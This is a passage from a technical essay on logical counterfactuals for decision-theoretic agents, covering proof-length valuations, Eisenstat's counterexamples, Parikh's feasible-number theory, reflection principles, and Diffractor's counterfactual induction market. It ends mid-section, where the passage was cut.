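Once Gödel's second incompleteness theorem has been proved, mathematicians add it to their stock of known results and cite it in one line. A reader of LaVictoire's post noted that the valuation fits badly with this practice. If the theorem is already among the axioms, the contradiction in Eisenstat's example is much easier to find.

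Suppose we add Gödel's theorem to the axioms, along with the standard facts about provability that its proof uses. These are all theorems of PA, so adding them doesn't change which sentences can be proved. But the contradiction might now take 40 lines instead of 1,000. The proof of U()=10 still takes 10 lines, and its refutation takes between 30 and 41, so its valuation falls from 0.99 to between 0.75 and 0.80. In Fallenstein's example, the proof of the best payoff might take 30 of the 40 lines. Its valuation would then be at most 41/71, or about 0.58, not far above 1/2.

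Adding a different lemma as an axiom reverses the answer. PA proves "if A()=1 then U()=0", which is why Eisenstat's example is a counterexample. With this theorem as an axiom, U()=0 follows from A()=1 in three lines. If it takes 12 lines to prove U()≠0, by first proving U()=10, then the payoff of 0 gets a valuation of 12/15, or 0.8. So the valuation can favor either payoff, depending on which of two equivalent lists of axioms we use.

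A defender could insist on choosing the list of axioms before looking at the decision problem. That would exclude a lemma about this particular agent, but not Gödel's theorem, which is a general result and as good a candidate for the list as any.

The size of the gap matters. If a proof is written as a list of lines, adding a fixed set of theorems as axioms shortens it by at most a constant number of lines, because we can replace each added theorem by its proof, which we need to write only once. If the gap grows without limit, as it does with the agent that does a longer and longer calculation, the constant eventually makes no difference. In Eisenstat's example, the constant is about as large as the whole gap.

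Even this protection disappears when infinitely many axioms are added. Buss's *Bounded Arithmetic, Proof Complexity and Two Papers of Parikh* describes a trick due to William Craig. For each theorem φ of PA, let k be the code number of a proof of φ, and take as an axiom the sentence "φ, and k=k". A computer can check whether a sentence is one of these axioms by decoding k and checking the proof. But every theorem now follows from a single axiom in a fixed number of lines. So if PA refutes A()=1 together with Con(PA), the new axioms give a refutation in that fixed number of lines, however long the original was.

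To exclude such axioms, the logician Rohit Parikh considered only systems with a finite number of axiom and rule patterns, in *Some results on the length of proofs* (1973). This condition rules out Craig's trick but still allows Gödel's theorem as an axiom, because that would add only one pattern.

### Parikh's theorem on feasible numbers

Parikh's earlier paper, *Existence and feasibility in arithmetic* (1971), describes a contradictory theory whose short proofs are provably safe. The paper is about feasible numbers, which are small enough for somebody to count to in practice. Zero is feasible, and adding one to a feasible number surely gives another feasible number. But nobody could count to 67 raised to the power 257⁷²⁹, a number that the logician Paul Bernays had used to question whether all the natural numbers are objects of the same kind.

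Parikh's theory adds a new predicate F to PA, where F(x) stands for "x is feasible". Carbone (1999), in *Cycling in Proofs and Feasibility*, lists the axioms, which amount to the following:

- 0 is feasible.
- If x and y are feasible, then so are x+1, x+y and x·y.
- Any number smaller than a feasible number is feasible.
- θ is not feasible, where θ is a fixed expression for some enormous number.

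The induction axioms of PA don't apply to formulas that contain F. If they did, a short induction would prove that every number is feasible, including θ. The theory is contradictory even without induction on F, because we can prove that 0 is feasible, then 1, and so on up to θ, but that proof has more than θ lines.

Parikh proved that if a proof in this theory is short enough compared with θ, and its conclusion does not contain F, then PA alone proves the conclusion. Since PA is sound, the conclusion is true. In particular, the theory has no short proof of 0=1.

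As a simple case, suppose a proof applies the axioms about F only to particular numbers, k times in all. We choose a cutoff c between 1 and θ, and read "x is feasible" as "x is smaller than c". Then 0 is feasible, anything below a feasible number is feasible, and θ is not. Only the axioms for addition and multiplication can fail, and they do so when they lead from numbers below c to a number that is not below c. Each use of these axioms therefore rules out the cutoffs above the numbers it starts from, up to and including the number it reaches. Squaring rules out the most, so k uses can rule out every cutoff only up to about 2 to the power 2ᵏ. If θ is larger than that, some cutoff remains for which every axiom, as used in the proof, is a true statement about ordinary numbers. Reading F this way turns the whole proof into a proof in PA.

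Proofs that use general statements about F can reach much larger numbers. Carbone gives a family of examples based on the lemma "for every x, if x is feasible then so is x²". Applying the lemma twice gives the same statement for x⁴, and applying that statement twice gives it for x¹⁶. Each round doubles the number of squarings. After n rounds, starting from 2, the proof has at most 10n+7 lines and corresponds to 2ⁿ squarings. For n = 10 it has at most 107 lines, while doing the squarings one at a time would take 1,024 steps.

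For this reason θ has to be enormous. According to Carbone, A. G. Dragalin found that a proof with N lines is safe if θ is greater than a tower of powers of 2 whose height is a tower of 39N fours, with 39N at the top. Sazonov's *On Feasible Numbers* (1995) describes a version in which θ is a tower of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ twos, and argues that a tower of 1,000 twos would be too small. Sazonov wanted a theory in which even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ counts as infeasible, and proposed dropping the cut rule, which allows a proof to establish a lemma and then use it, to get one. So lemmas shorten the proof of a contradiction in the theory with θ too, but there we can always make θ large enough to allow for them.

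A short proof can also use the false axiom to reach a true conclusion. In one of Carbone's examples, a short proof shows that θ is not smaller than a certain large number m. A few lines prove that m is feasible. If θ were smaller than m, θ would be feasible too, which contradicts the axiom about θ. The proof doesn't use the actual size of θ. Carbone points out that one cannot extract a proof in PA from an argument like this, even though PA does prove the conclusion, in general by a much longer proof.

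### Why the guarantee does not cover actions

Parikh's theorem shows that proofs from contradictory axioms can be reliable up to a definite length. LaVictoire's conjecture requires this kind of guarantee, but the theorem does not apply to a theory that contains A()=1.

The most direct obstacle is that Parikh's theorem guarantees that conclusions are true. If the agent actually takes action 2, then A()=1 is a false sentence of arithmetic, yet a theory that has it as an axiom proves it in one line. The conclusion we want, U()=10, is also false, because U() actually returns 5. A theorem that allowed only true conclusions would exclude the counterfactuals that the conjecture is supposed to identify.

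Parikh could also give the false axiom a harmless meaning. F is a new symbol, and PA doesn't settle which numbers are feasible, so in a short proof we can read F as "smaller than c". But A() is a particular program, and PA already settles what its code does. The nearest equivalent would be to treat A() as a new symbol with the value 1. This is the crude cut from the debate over Eisenstat's proof, and it fails when there is a differently written copy of the agent.

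Finally, Parikh could choose θ to suit the length of the proofs. In a decision problem, the two programs and the list of axioms determine how long the shortest proof of a contradiction is, and it may be a million lines or only 40.

A version of Parikh's theorem for actions might say that any statement with a short proof from A()=1 is true, provided its truth does not depend on the agent's action. Presumably the consistency of PA does not depend on the action, but the output of an exact copy of the agent does. To state the theorem, however, we would need to know which mathematical facts depend on the action, and we wanted a theory of logical counterfactuals in order to find that out.

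## Does assuming soundness instead of consistency help?

The soundness schema, Sound(PA), rules out a PA-proof of any falsehood, while the consistency statement Con(PA) rules out only a PA-proof of a contradiction, so assuming soundness should give an observer more short proofs. In LaVictoire's revised conjecture, a consequence is judged by the length of its proof from PA+n and the supposed action. A natural variant therefore uses Sound(PA) instead of the consistency statements. Eisenstat found a decision problem where this variant seems to fail. The soundness axioms give a short proof that an action yields 10, and the proof is just as short if the action would really have yielded nothing.

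### What the schema adds

Sound(PA) is the list of axioms □φ→φ, one for every sentence φ, which logicians call the local reflection principle. It has to be a list because the single sentence "everything that PA proves is true" needs a definition of truth, and Tarski showed that arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. The global reflection principle is a single sentence in a language with an added truth predicate. Halbach (2026) compares these principles in *Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment* and calls consistency a minimal condition of soundness.

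Con(PA) is the soundness axiom for ⊥. By Löb's theorem, PA also can't prove the soundness axiom for any other φ that it doesn't prove. When φ is □⊥, the axiom is "if PA proves that PA is inconsistent, then PA is inconsistent", which is equivalent to "if PA is consistent, then PA+1 is consistent". *The Consistency Hierarchy Thesis* (Meadows, 2025) uses the second form as an example of a true statement that PA cannot prove.

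The depth method shows what each of these axioms contributes:

| Soundness axiom | Depth at which it fails |
|---|---|
| □⊥→⊥, or Con(PA) | 0 only |
| □□⊥→□⊥ | 1 only |
| □□□⊥→□□⊥ | 2 only |

PA+n rules out the depths below n, so it is equivalent to PA with the first n axioms of this kind. The whole schema rules out every depth, so in a modal decision problem, PA+Sound(PA) refutes every action that the agent doesn't take. An observer therefore has to compare proof lengths.

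The schema proves no universal claims beyond those that the consistency statements together prove. A universal claim states that every number passes some test a computer can carry out. Con(PA) is an example, because it states that no number codes a PA-proof of 0=1. Goryachev proved in 1986 that every universal claim provable in PA+Sound(PA) is provable in some PA+n, as Kogure and Kurahashi (2023) report in *On the conservation results for local reflection principles*.

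The schema is stronger for other sentences. Let φ be "some theory in the series PA, PA+1, PA+2 and so on is inconsistent". No PA+n proves the soundness axiom □φ→φ. Let T be PA with ¬φ added. T proves all the axioms of PA+n, because ¬φ states that every theory in the series is consistent. If PA+n proved □φ→φ, T would therefore prove ¬□φ, which states that T is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, T would then be inconsistent, which is impossible because all its axioms are true.

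Halbach discusses the thesis that anyone who accepts a theory is committed to its soundness, then to the soundness of the enlarged theory, and so on. This would commit an observer who uses PA to the schema. The thesis is awkward for theories such as PA plus the false axiom □⊥, which contradicts its own consistency statement. PA is sound, so the commitment does no harm there, but it has no obvious stopping point. Beklemishev (1995), in *Iterated local reflection versus iterated consistency*, measures how fast the theory gets stronger as these commitments are added. Adding soundness once proves the same universal claims as adding the whole infinite series of consistency statements. Adding the soundness of the enlarged theory as well proves the same universal claims as adding infinitely many such series, one after another.

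### Soundness for short proofs

An agent that can run on a computer has to limit its search to proofs shorter than some length L, measured in symbols. The relevant statement for such an agent is bounded soundness, "if φ has a PA-proof shorter than L, then φ". PA proves this for each particular φ and L without any extra axiom. If φ has such a proof, PA proves φ. If φ has no such proof, PA can prove that by checking every string shorter than L.

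This verification is long because the number of strings grows exponentially with L. When φ is a contradiction, bounded soundness is the claim that no proof shorter than L derives a contradiction. Pudlák found proofs of this claim whose length is only polynomial in L, for sufficiently strong finitely axiomatized theories, although Krajíček and Pudlák (1989) note that one might expect exponential length to be unavoidable even in this case. Roughly, a proof shorter than L contains only formulas shorter than L, so the theory can define truth for formulas of that size and then show that each line of the proof is true. The same idea works for PA, even though it has infinitely many axioms.

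With Sound(PA), bounded soundness follows in a few lines, because any statement with a proof shorter than L is provable, and Sound(PA) implies that provable statements hold. The length of this argument grows only with the number of digits in L. PA can already prove each case of bounded soundness, but the schema makes the proofs much shorter.

PA can't achieve the same saving by itself. Harvey Friedman and Pudlák showed that a consistent theory T of this kind needs at least some fixed power of n symbols to prove that it has no contradiction shorter than n. The argument is a bounded version of Gödel's:

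1. Let G be the sentence "G has no T-proof shorter than m".
2. If G had such a proof, T could check the proof and so refute G. T would then have a contradiction no longer than some fixed power of m.
3. T is consistent, so G is true, and every proof of G has at least m symbols.
4. T can follow this reasoning briefly. A short proof that T has no contradiction up to that power of m would therefore give a short proof of G, which does not exist.

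Bounded soundness also complicates Löb's theorem. If the theorem still held with "provable" replaced by "provable in fewer than L symbols", PA would prove everything, because it proves bounded soundness for every φ, including false ones. Andrew Critch's bounded version uses a statement p(k) about a number k, and a length limit that grows faster than the logarithm of k. If a *single* PA-proof shows, for all large k, that p(k) is true whenever it has a proof within the limit, then PA proves p(k) for all sufficiently large k. The separate proofs of bounded soundness do not meet this condition, because each covers only one case.

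Pudlák's *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016) combines many cases differently. It defines a finite reflection principle for statements that some object of limited size passes a quick check. The principle has one sentence for each n, and all the instances for that n have short proofs from that sentence.

### Eisenstat's hard sentence

A comment under *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* gives Eisenstat's counterexample to the soundness variant. It has three parts:

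- X is a sentence of arithmetic such that neither X nor ¬X has a proof shorter than L in PA+Sound(PA).
- U() pays 10 for action a if X is true, and nothing for action a if X is false. It pays 5 for any other action.
- A() takes action a if PA has a proof shorter than L of "if A()=a then U()=10". Otherwise it takes action b.

With Con(PA) as X and no limit on the search, this would be Eisenstat's earlier example.

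The agent actually takes action b and gets 5. If its search succeeded, it would return a, and PA could verify this computation. PA would then prove A()=a, therefore U()=10, and therefore X. (This proof of X includes a check of the proof that the agent found, so it may be somewhat longer than L. To be safe, we should choose an X with no proof shorter than a suitable power of L.)

If the agent had taken action a, it seems clear that the payoff would have depended on X alone. It would have been 10 if X is true and 0 if X is false. But consider what follows from PA, Sound(PA) and the supposition A()=a:

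1. The code of A() returns a only if the search succeeds. So PA has a proof shorter than L of "if A()=a then U()=10".
2. By the soundness axiom for that sentence, if A()=a then U()=10.
3. Since A()=a, U()=10.

(The comment introduces this as a proof of U()=0, which is a slip for U()=10.)

This proof never evaluates X. It has to quote X and L because they appear in the programs, but its length doesn't depend on whether X is true. For example, suppose X is the claim that some enormously long calculation returns an even number. Suppose also that one universe pays 10 for action a if X is true, and another pays 10 for action a if X is false. Each universe has its own copy of the agent, with the code adjusted to match. In both cases the axioms give a short proof that action a pays 10, although it can pay 10 in only one of them. If the opposite conclusion has no short proof in either universe, the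 soundness variant is wrong about one of them, and we can know this without doing the calculation.

### How hard is it to prove the other payoff?

The proviso is the weak point. The comment argues that a short proof of U()=0 would include a short proof of ¬X, and that supposing A()=a should not help to refute a sentence unrelated to the decision problem. This argument is only heuristic, as the comment acknowledges, because the axioms are inconsistent and so eventually prove ¬X.

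Since U()=10 has a short proof, a short proof of U()=0 would give a short refutation of A()=a from PA+Sound(PA). Refuting A()=a means proving that the agent's search fails. The search would succeed if X had a PA-proof a little shorter than L, so a short refutation of A()=a would also give a short proof that X has no such PA-proof.

Such proofs seem hard to find in general. Resolution is a simple proof system for propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not". *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* (Pudlák, 2020) uses Atserias and Müller's result that it is hard to prove in Resolution that Resolution proofs must be long.

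Saying that X has no short PA-proof amounts to saying that PA + ¬X has no short proof of a contradiction. *Toward a Characterization of Simulation Between Arithmetic Theories* (Monroe 2026) studies when a theory S can prove, with proofs of length polynomial in n, that S plus a true sentence φ has no contradiction shorter than n. S can do this if a suitable translation turns proofs in S + φ into proofs in S without making them much longer. Pudlák conjectures that S can't do this if φ is Con(S). As of July 2026, according to Monroe, nobody had proved for even one sound theory S and true sentence φ that the proofs must outgrow every polynomial. Such a result would imply NP≠coNP, meaning that no propositional proof system has polynomial-length proofs of all tautologies.

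Eisenstat's example needs much less than that. The length of the proof of U()=10 grows only with the number of digits in L, so it is enough if the length of the proof of U()=0 grows like the square root or the tenth root of L. The discussion under LaVictoire's post did not settle whether it does, and the answer depends on X. The two cases below are an independent check, not published results.

In the first case, X is "PA+Sound(PA) is consistent". This sentence meets Eisenstat's condition, because PA+Sound(PA) proves neither X nor ¬X, however long the proof. But we can refute A()=a without deciding X:

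1. Suppose that A()=a. The search succeeded, and PA can verify this, so PA proves X.
2. X implies Con(PA), so PA proves its own consistency.
3. By Gödel's theorem PA is inconsistent, which contradicts the soundness axiom for ⊥.

This refutation is essentially a proof of Gödel's theorem, and its length is fixed apart from the digits of L. U()=0 therefore has a proof of about that length, and raising L does not widen the gap. The verdict of 10 happens to be right for this X, but the case shows that the heuristic argument can fail even when X has no proof or refutation.

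In the second case, the gap does grow. Let X be the false claim that PA+Sound(PA) has a contradiction shorter than k, where k is a suitable small root of L. The agent takes action b, because a successful search would make X true. If it had taken action a, it should have received 0. Suppose that the contradictory axioms nevertheless had a short proof of U()=0:

1. Together with the short proof of U()=10, this would give a short refutation of A()=a from PA+Sound(PA).
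2. If PA+Sound(PA) had a contradiction shorter than k, PA could check it and so prove X in fewer than L symbols. The agent's search would succeed, and it would take action a. PA+Sound(PA) can prove this implication briefly.
3. So the short refutation of A()=a would give PA+Sound(PA) a short proof that it has no contradiction shorter than k.
4. By the result of Friedman and Pudlák, every such proof has at least some fixed power of k symbols.

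The length of the proof of U()=0 must therefore grow like a power of L, while the length of the proof of U()=10 grows like the number of digits in L. This ¬X may have a proof shorter than L, so X doesn't quite meet Eisenstat's original condition, but ¬X is still hard enough to prove that the comparison fails. The soundness variant gives the wrong payoff here. It also implies that PA+Sound(PA) would have had a short contradiction if the agent had acted differently.

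### The reach of the example

LaVictoire's note that the revised conjecture fails refers to this example. But the conjecture uses consistency statements rather than soundness and covers only modal problems, so whether it fails depends on both differences.

The choice of axioms makes no difference if X is a universal claim, because Con(PA) is then enough. Suppose that A()=a. As before, the search succeeded and PA can verify this, so PA proves X. If X were false, it would have a counterexample that PA could check, so PA would also refute X and be inconsistent. Con(PA) therefore implies that X is true, and U()=10. One of Kogure and Kurahashi's proofs also uses the fact that consistency implies soundness for universal claims.

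This proof is longer than the one from Sound(PA) because it needs the general fact that PA can verify a successful search, but its length still depends on L only through L's digits. The proof also works when X is about the result of a calculation that is sure to end, since PA can refute any false claim of that kind by following the calculation. This covers both the claim about an even number and the false claim about a contradiction shorter than k. For the claim about a contradiction, moving from PA+1 to PA+2 or beyond doesn't give a quick proof of ¬X either, because PA+Sound(PA) already proves all the axioms in the series and has no short proof of ¬X.

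If X states that some program eventually halts, Con(PA) may not be enough to infer X from "PA proves X". A consistent theory can prove a false claim of this kind. For example, PA plus □⊥ is consistent but proves that a search for a contradiction in PA will succeed. The inference then requires a soundness axiom or sometimes a stronger consistency statement.

The restriction to modal problems excludes the example. The □ in a modal formula stands for a proof of any length, while Eisenstat's agent considers only proofs shorter than L. An arbitrary sentence X is not a modal formula either. If we replace X with a modal sentence without variables, it can't be hard in the same way, because the depth method evaluates it in at most about its length times its number of boxes steps, and a strong enough PA+n can follow the evaluation. So the example doesn't strictly refute the conjecture that LaVictoire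 stated.

That leaves little in the conjecture's favor. LaVictoire hoped a more general version might hold, but Eisenstat's example rules out the obvious generalization to programs with bounded proof searches, the only kind a computer can always complete.

### Reasoning backward a short way

One commenter on LaVictoire's post at first thought the verdict of 10 was correct, because a payoff of 10 seemed to follow clearly from PA, its soundness and A()=a. The argument just reasons back from the action to the mathematical fact that must have produced it, namely that X has a short proof. The commenter wasn't bothered by the lack of a counterfactual in which the agent takes action a and X is false.

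The commenter then had second thoughts, because Garrabrant's original conjecture had failed through the same kind of reasoning. They considered simply replacing every copy of the agent's code in the universe program with the action a, but saw that this would miss a different algorithm that depends on the same mathematical facts.

The commenter still considered proof length the best current candidate for "objective" counterfactuals, because a theory has to reason backward a short way from actions into mathematics to handle logically related algorithms. The verdict in Eisenstat's example also still looked right to the commenter.

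Suppose a second program, written differently, runs the same search as the agent and turns on a lamp if the search succeeds. If the agent had taken action a, the lamp should presumably have been on. To conclude this, we have to reason back from the action to the search. But we don't also want to conclude that a long calculation would have returned an even number instead of an odd one. A correct theory would let the result of the search vary with the action but keep the result of the calculation fixed.

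We cannot use proof length to draw this line, because getting from a successful search to X takes only one more step. The soundness axiom supplies that step, and if X is a universal claim, Con(PA) supplies it with a little more work. Without either axiom, the obvious way to get to X is to prove bounded soundness in PA, and the length of that proof grows like a power of L. So we could block the wrong conclusion by removing Con(PA) from the axioms, but Con(PA) gave the right payoff in Eisenstat's earlier example.

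The verdict also looks less convincing for some choices of X. It may sound acceptable to say that an unspecified hard sentence would have been true if the agent had found a proof of it, but it sounds much worse to say that PA+Sound(PA) would have had a contradiction. Eisenstat later said there was nothing deep about the example, since it is easy to produce sentences that are difficult to evaluate.

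### When the agent can simulate the predictor

Another reader of LaVictoire's post raised a version of Newcomb's problem called "agent simulates predictor". The agent can simulate the predictor, while the predictor has to rely on a limited search for proofs about the agent. This is a natural test of the commenter's defense of proof length, because the predictor is an algorithm logically related to the agent but not a copy of it.

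Suppose the agent actually takes both boxes, and we want to know what it would have received from taking only one. LaVictoire guessed about 1/2 for a full box and about 1/2 for an empty one, assuming the axioms of ZFC (the standard theory of sets), Sound(ZFC), and that the agent takes one box.

The guess is plausible because the relevant soundness axiom is "if ZFC proves that the agent takes one box, then it takes one box". We have supposed that the agent takes one box, and the axiom doesn't let us infer from this that a short proof of it exists. In Eisenstat's example we could infer that a proof existed, because the agent took action a only after finding one. Without such a link between action and proof, the axioms may give no proof of the box's contents that is much shorter than a proof of the contradiction itself. For example, if the shortest contradiction has 1,000 lines and neither payoff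 has a proof shorter than 900 lines, both valuations lie between about 0.47 and 0.53.

This verdict might be reasonable, since an agent could take one box for a simple reason that the predictor can discover or after a long calculation that the predictor cannot follow, and the supposition doesn't specify which. One forum commenter thought it might be easier to solve such problems directly than to define logical counterfactuals, because one can at least tell whether an agent has won.

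An agent would still need to compare its actions. If we treat the valuations as probabilities, taking one box is worth about 500,000, more than the 1,000 the agent actually gets by taking both. But LaVictoire's valuations do not always add up as probabilities should, so the 500,000 has no clear meaning yet.

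## Can proof lengths be turned into something like probabilities?

Ordinary probabilities always add up, unlike LaVictoire's valuations, but they give little guidance about a supposition that a reasoner has learned to disbelieve. A researcher who posts as Diffractor tried to combine the advantages of both in a market that sets separate prices for each set of assumptions, including contradictory ones. No trader can exploit these prices, which obey most laws of probability. But the market would still give some of the earlier wrong answers about actions.

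### A market in mathematical sentences

Logical induction, the market method that Demski applied to Troll Bridge, assigns probabilities to sentences before anyone has proved or refuted them. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats the probability of a sentence as the price of a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A slow theorem prover outputs new theorems each day while simulated traders buy and sell shares. The market is a logical inductor if no trader with a fast (polynomial-time) strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. The paper gives a very inefficient algorithm for computing such prices and proves that in the limit they obey the laws of probability.

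The prices often become accurate long before the theorem prover settles the sentences. Suppose a fast program writes out a series of refutable sentences whose disproofs rapidly get longer. The price of the nth sentence on day n approaches 0, even if the theorem prover needs another billion days to refute it. Otherwise, a trader could profit by selling the overpriced shares.

This makes conditional probabilities easy to manipulate. The probability of φ given ψ is the price of "φ and ψ" divided by the price of ψ. Suppose ψ costs a hundredth of a cent. A trader can then change the conditional probability from 0 to 1 by raising the price of "φ and ψ" from zero to a hundredth of a cent, while spending almost nothing.

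Garrabrant and colleagues prove that conditioning a logical inductor on ψ gives a logical inductor for the old axioms plus ψ. But the guarantees apply only to consistent axioms, so they don't cover a ψ that the old axioms refute. In their example, a mathematician in 1993 might have said that if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, there would be non-modular elliptic curves. A logical inductor that had not yet seen a proof of the theorem would probably also give reasonable answers, because its prices would have to allow for the theorem being false. But the price of a refuted sentence goes to 0 in the limit, and the researchers give no guarantee about what follows from such a sentence.

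### Bets on actions that never happen

Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* shows how these conditional probabilities can mislead an agent in the five-and-ten problem. The agent takes whichever action has the higher expected payoff according to the market. Suppose one trader starts with most of the money and bets that the payoff will be 5 if the agent takes the five and, say, 0 if it takes the ten. The other traders are too poor to correct the prices, so the agent takes the five.

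The trader was right about the five. The bet about the ten is void because the agent didn't take the ten, so the trader gets the stake back and can place the same bets the next day. The agent can go on taking the five forever, and the market still counts as a logical inductor because nobody can profit from its mistake.

A reader suggested funding traders to keep the market's probability for every action above some minimum. The reply was that Garrabrant's trader would not lose money from this, because it loses money only if the agent actually takes the ten. The agent could take each action at random with a small probability, and in this problem it would then learn to take the ten almost all the time. But some random actions could be disastrous. Random actions also mislead the agent if it gets a large reward for being *predicted* to take the five and the predictor can't foresee which actions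 will be random. Experimenting then doesn't change the prediction, so the agent learns to take the ten and misses the reward.

*Training Garrabrant Inductors to Predict Counterfactuals* describes a market whose traders receive a possible action as input, so each action has its own prices. Diffractor's market has separate prices for every finite set of assumptions and uses proof lengths to settle bets about assumptions that are false. According to the forum archive GreaterWrong (2019), Diffractor published the idea in three posts on 17 December 2019.

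### Dividing one proof length by another

In the opening post, *Counterfactual Induction*, Diffractor argues that people don't seem to judge a "what if" by dividing one probability by another. To work out what a lumber shortage in Estonia would do to the price of pencils, we imagine the shortage and ask what happens to pencils, rather than estimating the probability that both happen and dividing it by the probability of the shortage.

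Let A be a finite set of assumptions. A disproof of φ given A is a proof of a contradiction from A and φ together. Diffractor's initial formula for the value of φ was:

V(φ) = length of the shortest disproof of φ given A / length of the shortest disproof of A

If A and φ together quickly lead to a contradiction but A alone does not, φ gets a low value. If A is consistent but refutes φ, the denominator is infinite and φ gets 0, as it should. If A is consistent and doesn't refute φ, both lengths are infinite and the formula is undefined.

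The formula also gives bad answers when φ has nothing to do with the contradiction in A. Suppose the shortest disproof of A has 1,000 lines, and that neither φ nor not-φ makes it any shorter. Then both get 1,000/1,000, or 1. (LaVictoire's valuation would give each of them about 1/2.)

In a market, the values of φ and not-φ need to add up to 1. A trader can then buy φ at 0.40, wait until its price rises to 0.60, and buy not-φ at 0.40. The pair costs 0.80 and is worth 1. The chance to make such profits forces prices to settle. This argument fails if the pair has no fixed value.

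### The five conditions

Diffractor's solution was to use the ratio only as an upper limit. Suppose again that the shortest disproof of A has 1,000 lines, that φ has a disproof of 300 lines, and that not-φ has one of 800. Then the value of φ is at most 0.3 and the value of not-φ is at most 0.8. Since the two values must add up to 1, the value of φ is between 0.2 and 0.3. If φ is unrelated to the contradiction, it can have any value from 0 to 1.

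This works only if the two limits add up to at least 1. Diffractor therefore counts proof lengths so that a disproof of φ and a disproof of ψ can be combined into a disproof of "φ or ψ" that is no longer than the two together. The combined disproof is a proof by cases in which the step that joins the cases adds no length.

Equivalent sentences cause another problem. Suppose φ and ψ are enormously long sentences that are equivalent by propositional logic. Their disproofs may be so long that the upper limits don't restrict their values, so φ could be worth 0.2 and not-ψ 0.3. But Diffractor wants equivalent sentences to have equal prices, so the prices of φ and not-ψ must add up to 1. A trader could then pay a total of 1 to bet against both and collect 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5. To prevent this, equivalent sentences must also have equal values.

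That requirement can conflict with the upper limits. Suppose φ and ψ each have a 100-line disproof, and that ψ is equivalent to not-φ, but proving the equivalence takes 800 lines. The shortest disproof of A might then have 1,000 lines, which limits the values of φ and ψ to 0.1 each. But ψ must have the same value as not-φ, so the values of φ and ψ must add up to 1.

Diffractor fixed this by changing the denominator to N, the length of the shortest disproof, given A, of any sentence that follows from A by propositional logic alone. In the example, "φ or ψ" is such a sentence, and it has a disproof of 200 lines. If no such sentence has a shorter disproof, N is 200 and the limits are 0.5 each, so the values can add up to 1.

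The final definition has five conditions:

1. The value of φ is at most the length of its shortest disproof given A, divided by N.
2. Sentences that are equivalent by propositional logic, given A, have equal values.
3. The values of φ and not-φ add up to 1.
4. The assumptions in A, joined into one sentence, have a value of 1, because they are true in the world we are imagining.
5. The value of "φ or ψ" is at most the value of φ plus the value of ψ. This is called subadditivity, and it reflects the fact that we can disprove "φ or ψ" by disproving each half.

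A reader objected that N would always be tiny, because a contradictory A implies a contradiction, which could itself be chosen as the sentence to disprove. Diffractor replied that the sentence has to follow from A by *propositional* logic, which can't derive the contradiction alone if it depends on facts about numbers or programs. The reader then pointed out that the ratio for any propositional consequence of A is at least 1, and can be higher. This isn't a problem, because the ratio is only an upper limit, and conditions 2 and 4 give all these sentences a value of exactly 1.

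### Four exclusive events

Probabilities satisfy a stricter version of condition 5, in which the two sides are equal when φ and ψ can't both be true. Diffractor gives an example in which values based on proof lengths can't satisfy it. Take four events, exactly one of which happens. Suppose that, given A, it takes 500 lines to refute any one of them, 500 to refute "one of these two" or "one of these three", and 1,000 to refute "one of these four". If N is 1,000, every group of one, two or three events has a value of at most 1/2. The events outside a group also form a group of one, two or three, and the two values must add up to 1, so each is exactly 1/2. But the stricter condition also requires the value of a group of two to be the sum of the values of its events, which is 1.

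Four statements have the form "one of these three events happens", and each event appears in three of them. Under any probability distribution, the statements' probabilities therefore add up to 3, but their values add up to only 2. If the market's prices were probabilities, a trader could bet against all four statements for 4 − 3 = 1 and collect 4 − 2 = 2. (Diffractor describes the trader as buying the statements, but the profit comes from betting against them.) The market can avoid this loss only if its prices are not a probability distribution.

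In LaVictoire's example, the valuations of "φ and ψ" and "φ and not ψ" add up to more than the valuation of φ. This is compatible with condition 5, because subadditivity allows it.

An agent could still have trouble calculating an expected payoff. With only two possible payoffs, the values add up to 1 and the agent can average as usual. This would give a meaning to the 500,000 in the version of Newcomb's problem where a full box and an empty box were each worth about 1/2. But suppose the four events are payoffs of 0, 10, 20 and 30. If we multiply each payoff by its value and add the results, we get 30, as if the best payoff were certain. We could instead multiply 10 by the value of each of the events "at least 10", "at least 20" and "at least 30" and add the results, which gives 15. The two methods always agree for probabilities, but they don't agree here, and Diffractor doesn't choose between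 them in the posts.

### Prices that nobody can exploit

*Counterfactual Induction Algorithm Sketch Fixpoint Proof* describes the market. A program goes through all proofs and records how quickly each finite set of sentences leads to a contradiction. It also reports when it has ruled out a contradiction up to a given length. Traders can bet against any sentence under any set of assumptions that is not contradictory by propositional logic alone. A bet against φ earns the price of φ minus its value. Traders bet on φ by betting against not-φ.

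The five conditions usually allow many values, and the program finds the proof lengths only gradually. The algorithm therefore evaluates each trader's holdings by the worst case among all values that fit the lengths found so far. On any day this involves finitely many linear inequalities, so a computer can find the worst case by standard methods.

The main theorem is that for any combined trading strategy that responds continuously to prices, there are prices at which the strategy makes no profit, whichever permitted values turn out to be correct. The proof goes roughly as follows:

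1. Start with some prices and see which sentences the strategy bets against at those prices.
2. Find all the permitted prices that make the total price of those sentences as low as possible, counting each sentence once for every share.
3. By Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, some prices are among the results of their own step 2. At these prices, the sentences that the strategy bets against already have the lowest total price possible.
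4. The strategy earns that total minus the total value of the same sentences. Since no permitted values give a lower total, the strategy can't make a profit.

An algorithm can find prices that come as close to this as desired by trying one possibility after another.

This would prevent the trick in Garrabrant's five-and-ten problem. Suppose a trader tries to push down the price of "the payoff is 10" under the assumption that the agent takes the ten. That payoff follows from the assumption in a few lines, so if refuting the assumption takes a long calculation, "the payoff is 10" has a value near 1. The trader then loses money even though the agent never takes the ten.

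### Do such values always exist?

If no values satisfied all five conditions, the algorithm could not judge the traders' holdings. In the opening post, Diffractor was fairly sure that suitable values always exist and could satisfy the first four conditions together, but had trouble adding subadditivity and asked readers for counterexamples. The algorithm post assumes that the values exist.

*Counterfactual Induction Lemma 4* supplies a missing step in the proof of the main theorem. The market's prices are monotone, meaning that if φ implies ψ by propositional logic, given A, ψ's price is at least as high as φ's. Diffractor thought that the values might not be monotone, because a complicated sentence can be harder to disprove than a simple one it implies. The lemma states that for any permitted values, there are monotone ones that are no higher for any sentence. It starts from permitted values,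 so it doesn't prove that any exist.

However, the lemma has a much shorter proof, and a variant of Diffractor's long proof shows that suitable values exist. Both arguments below come from an independent check and have not been published.

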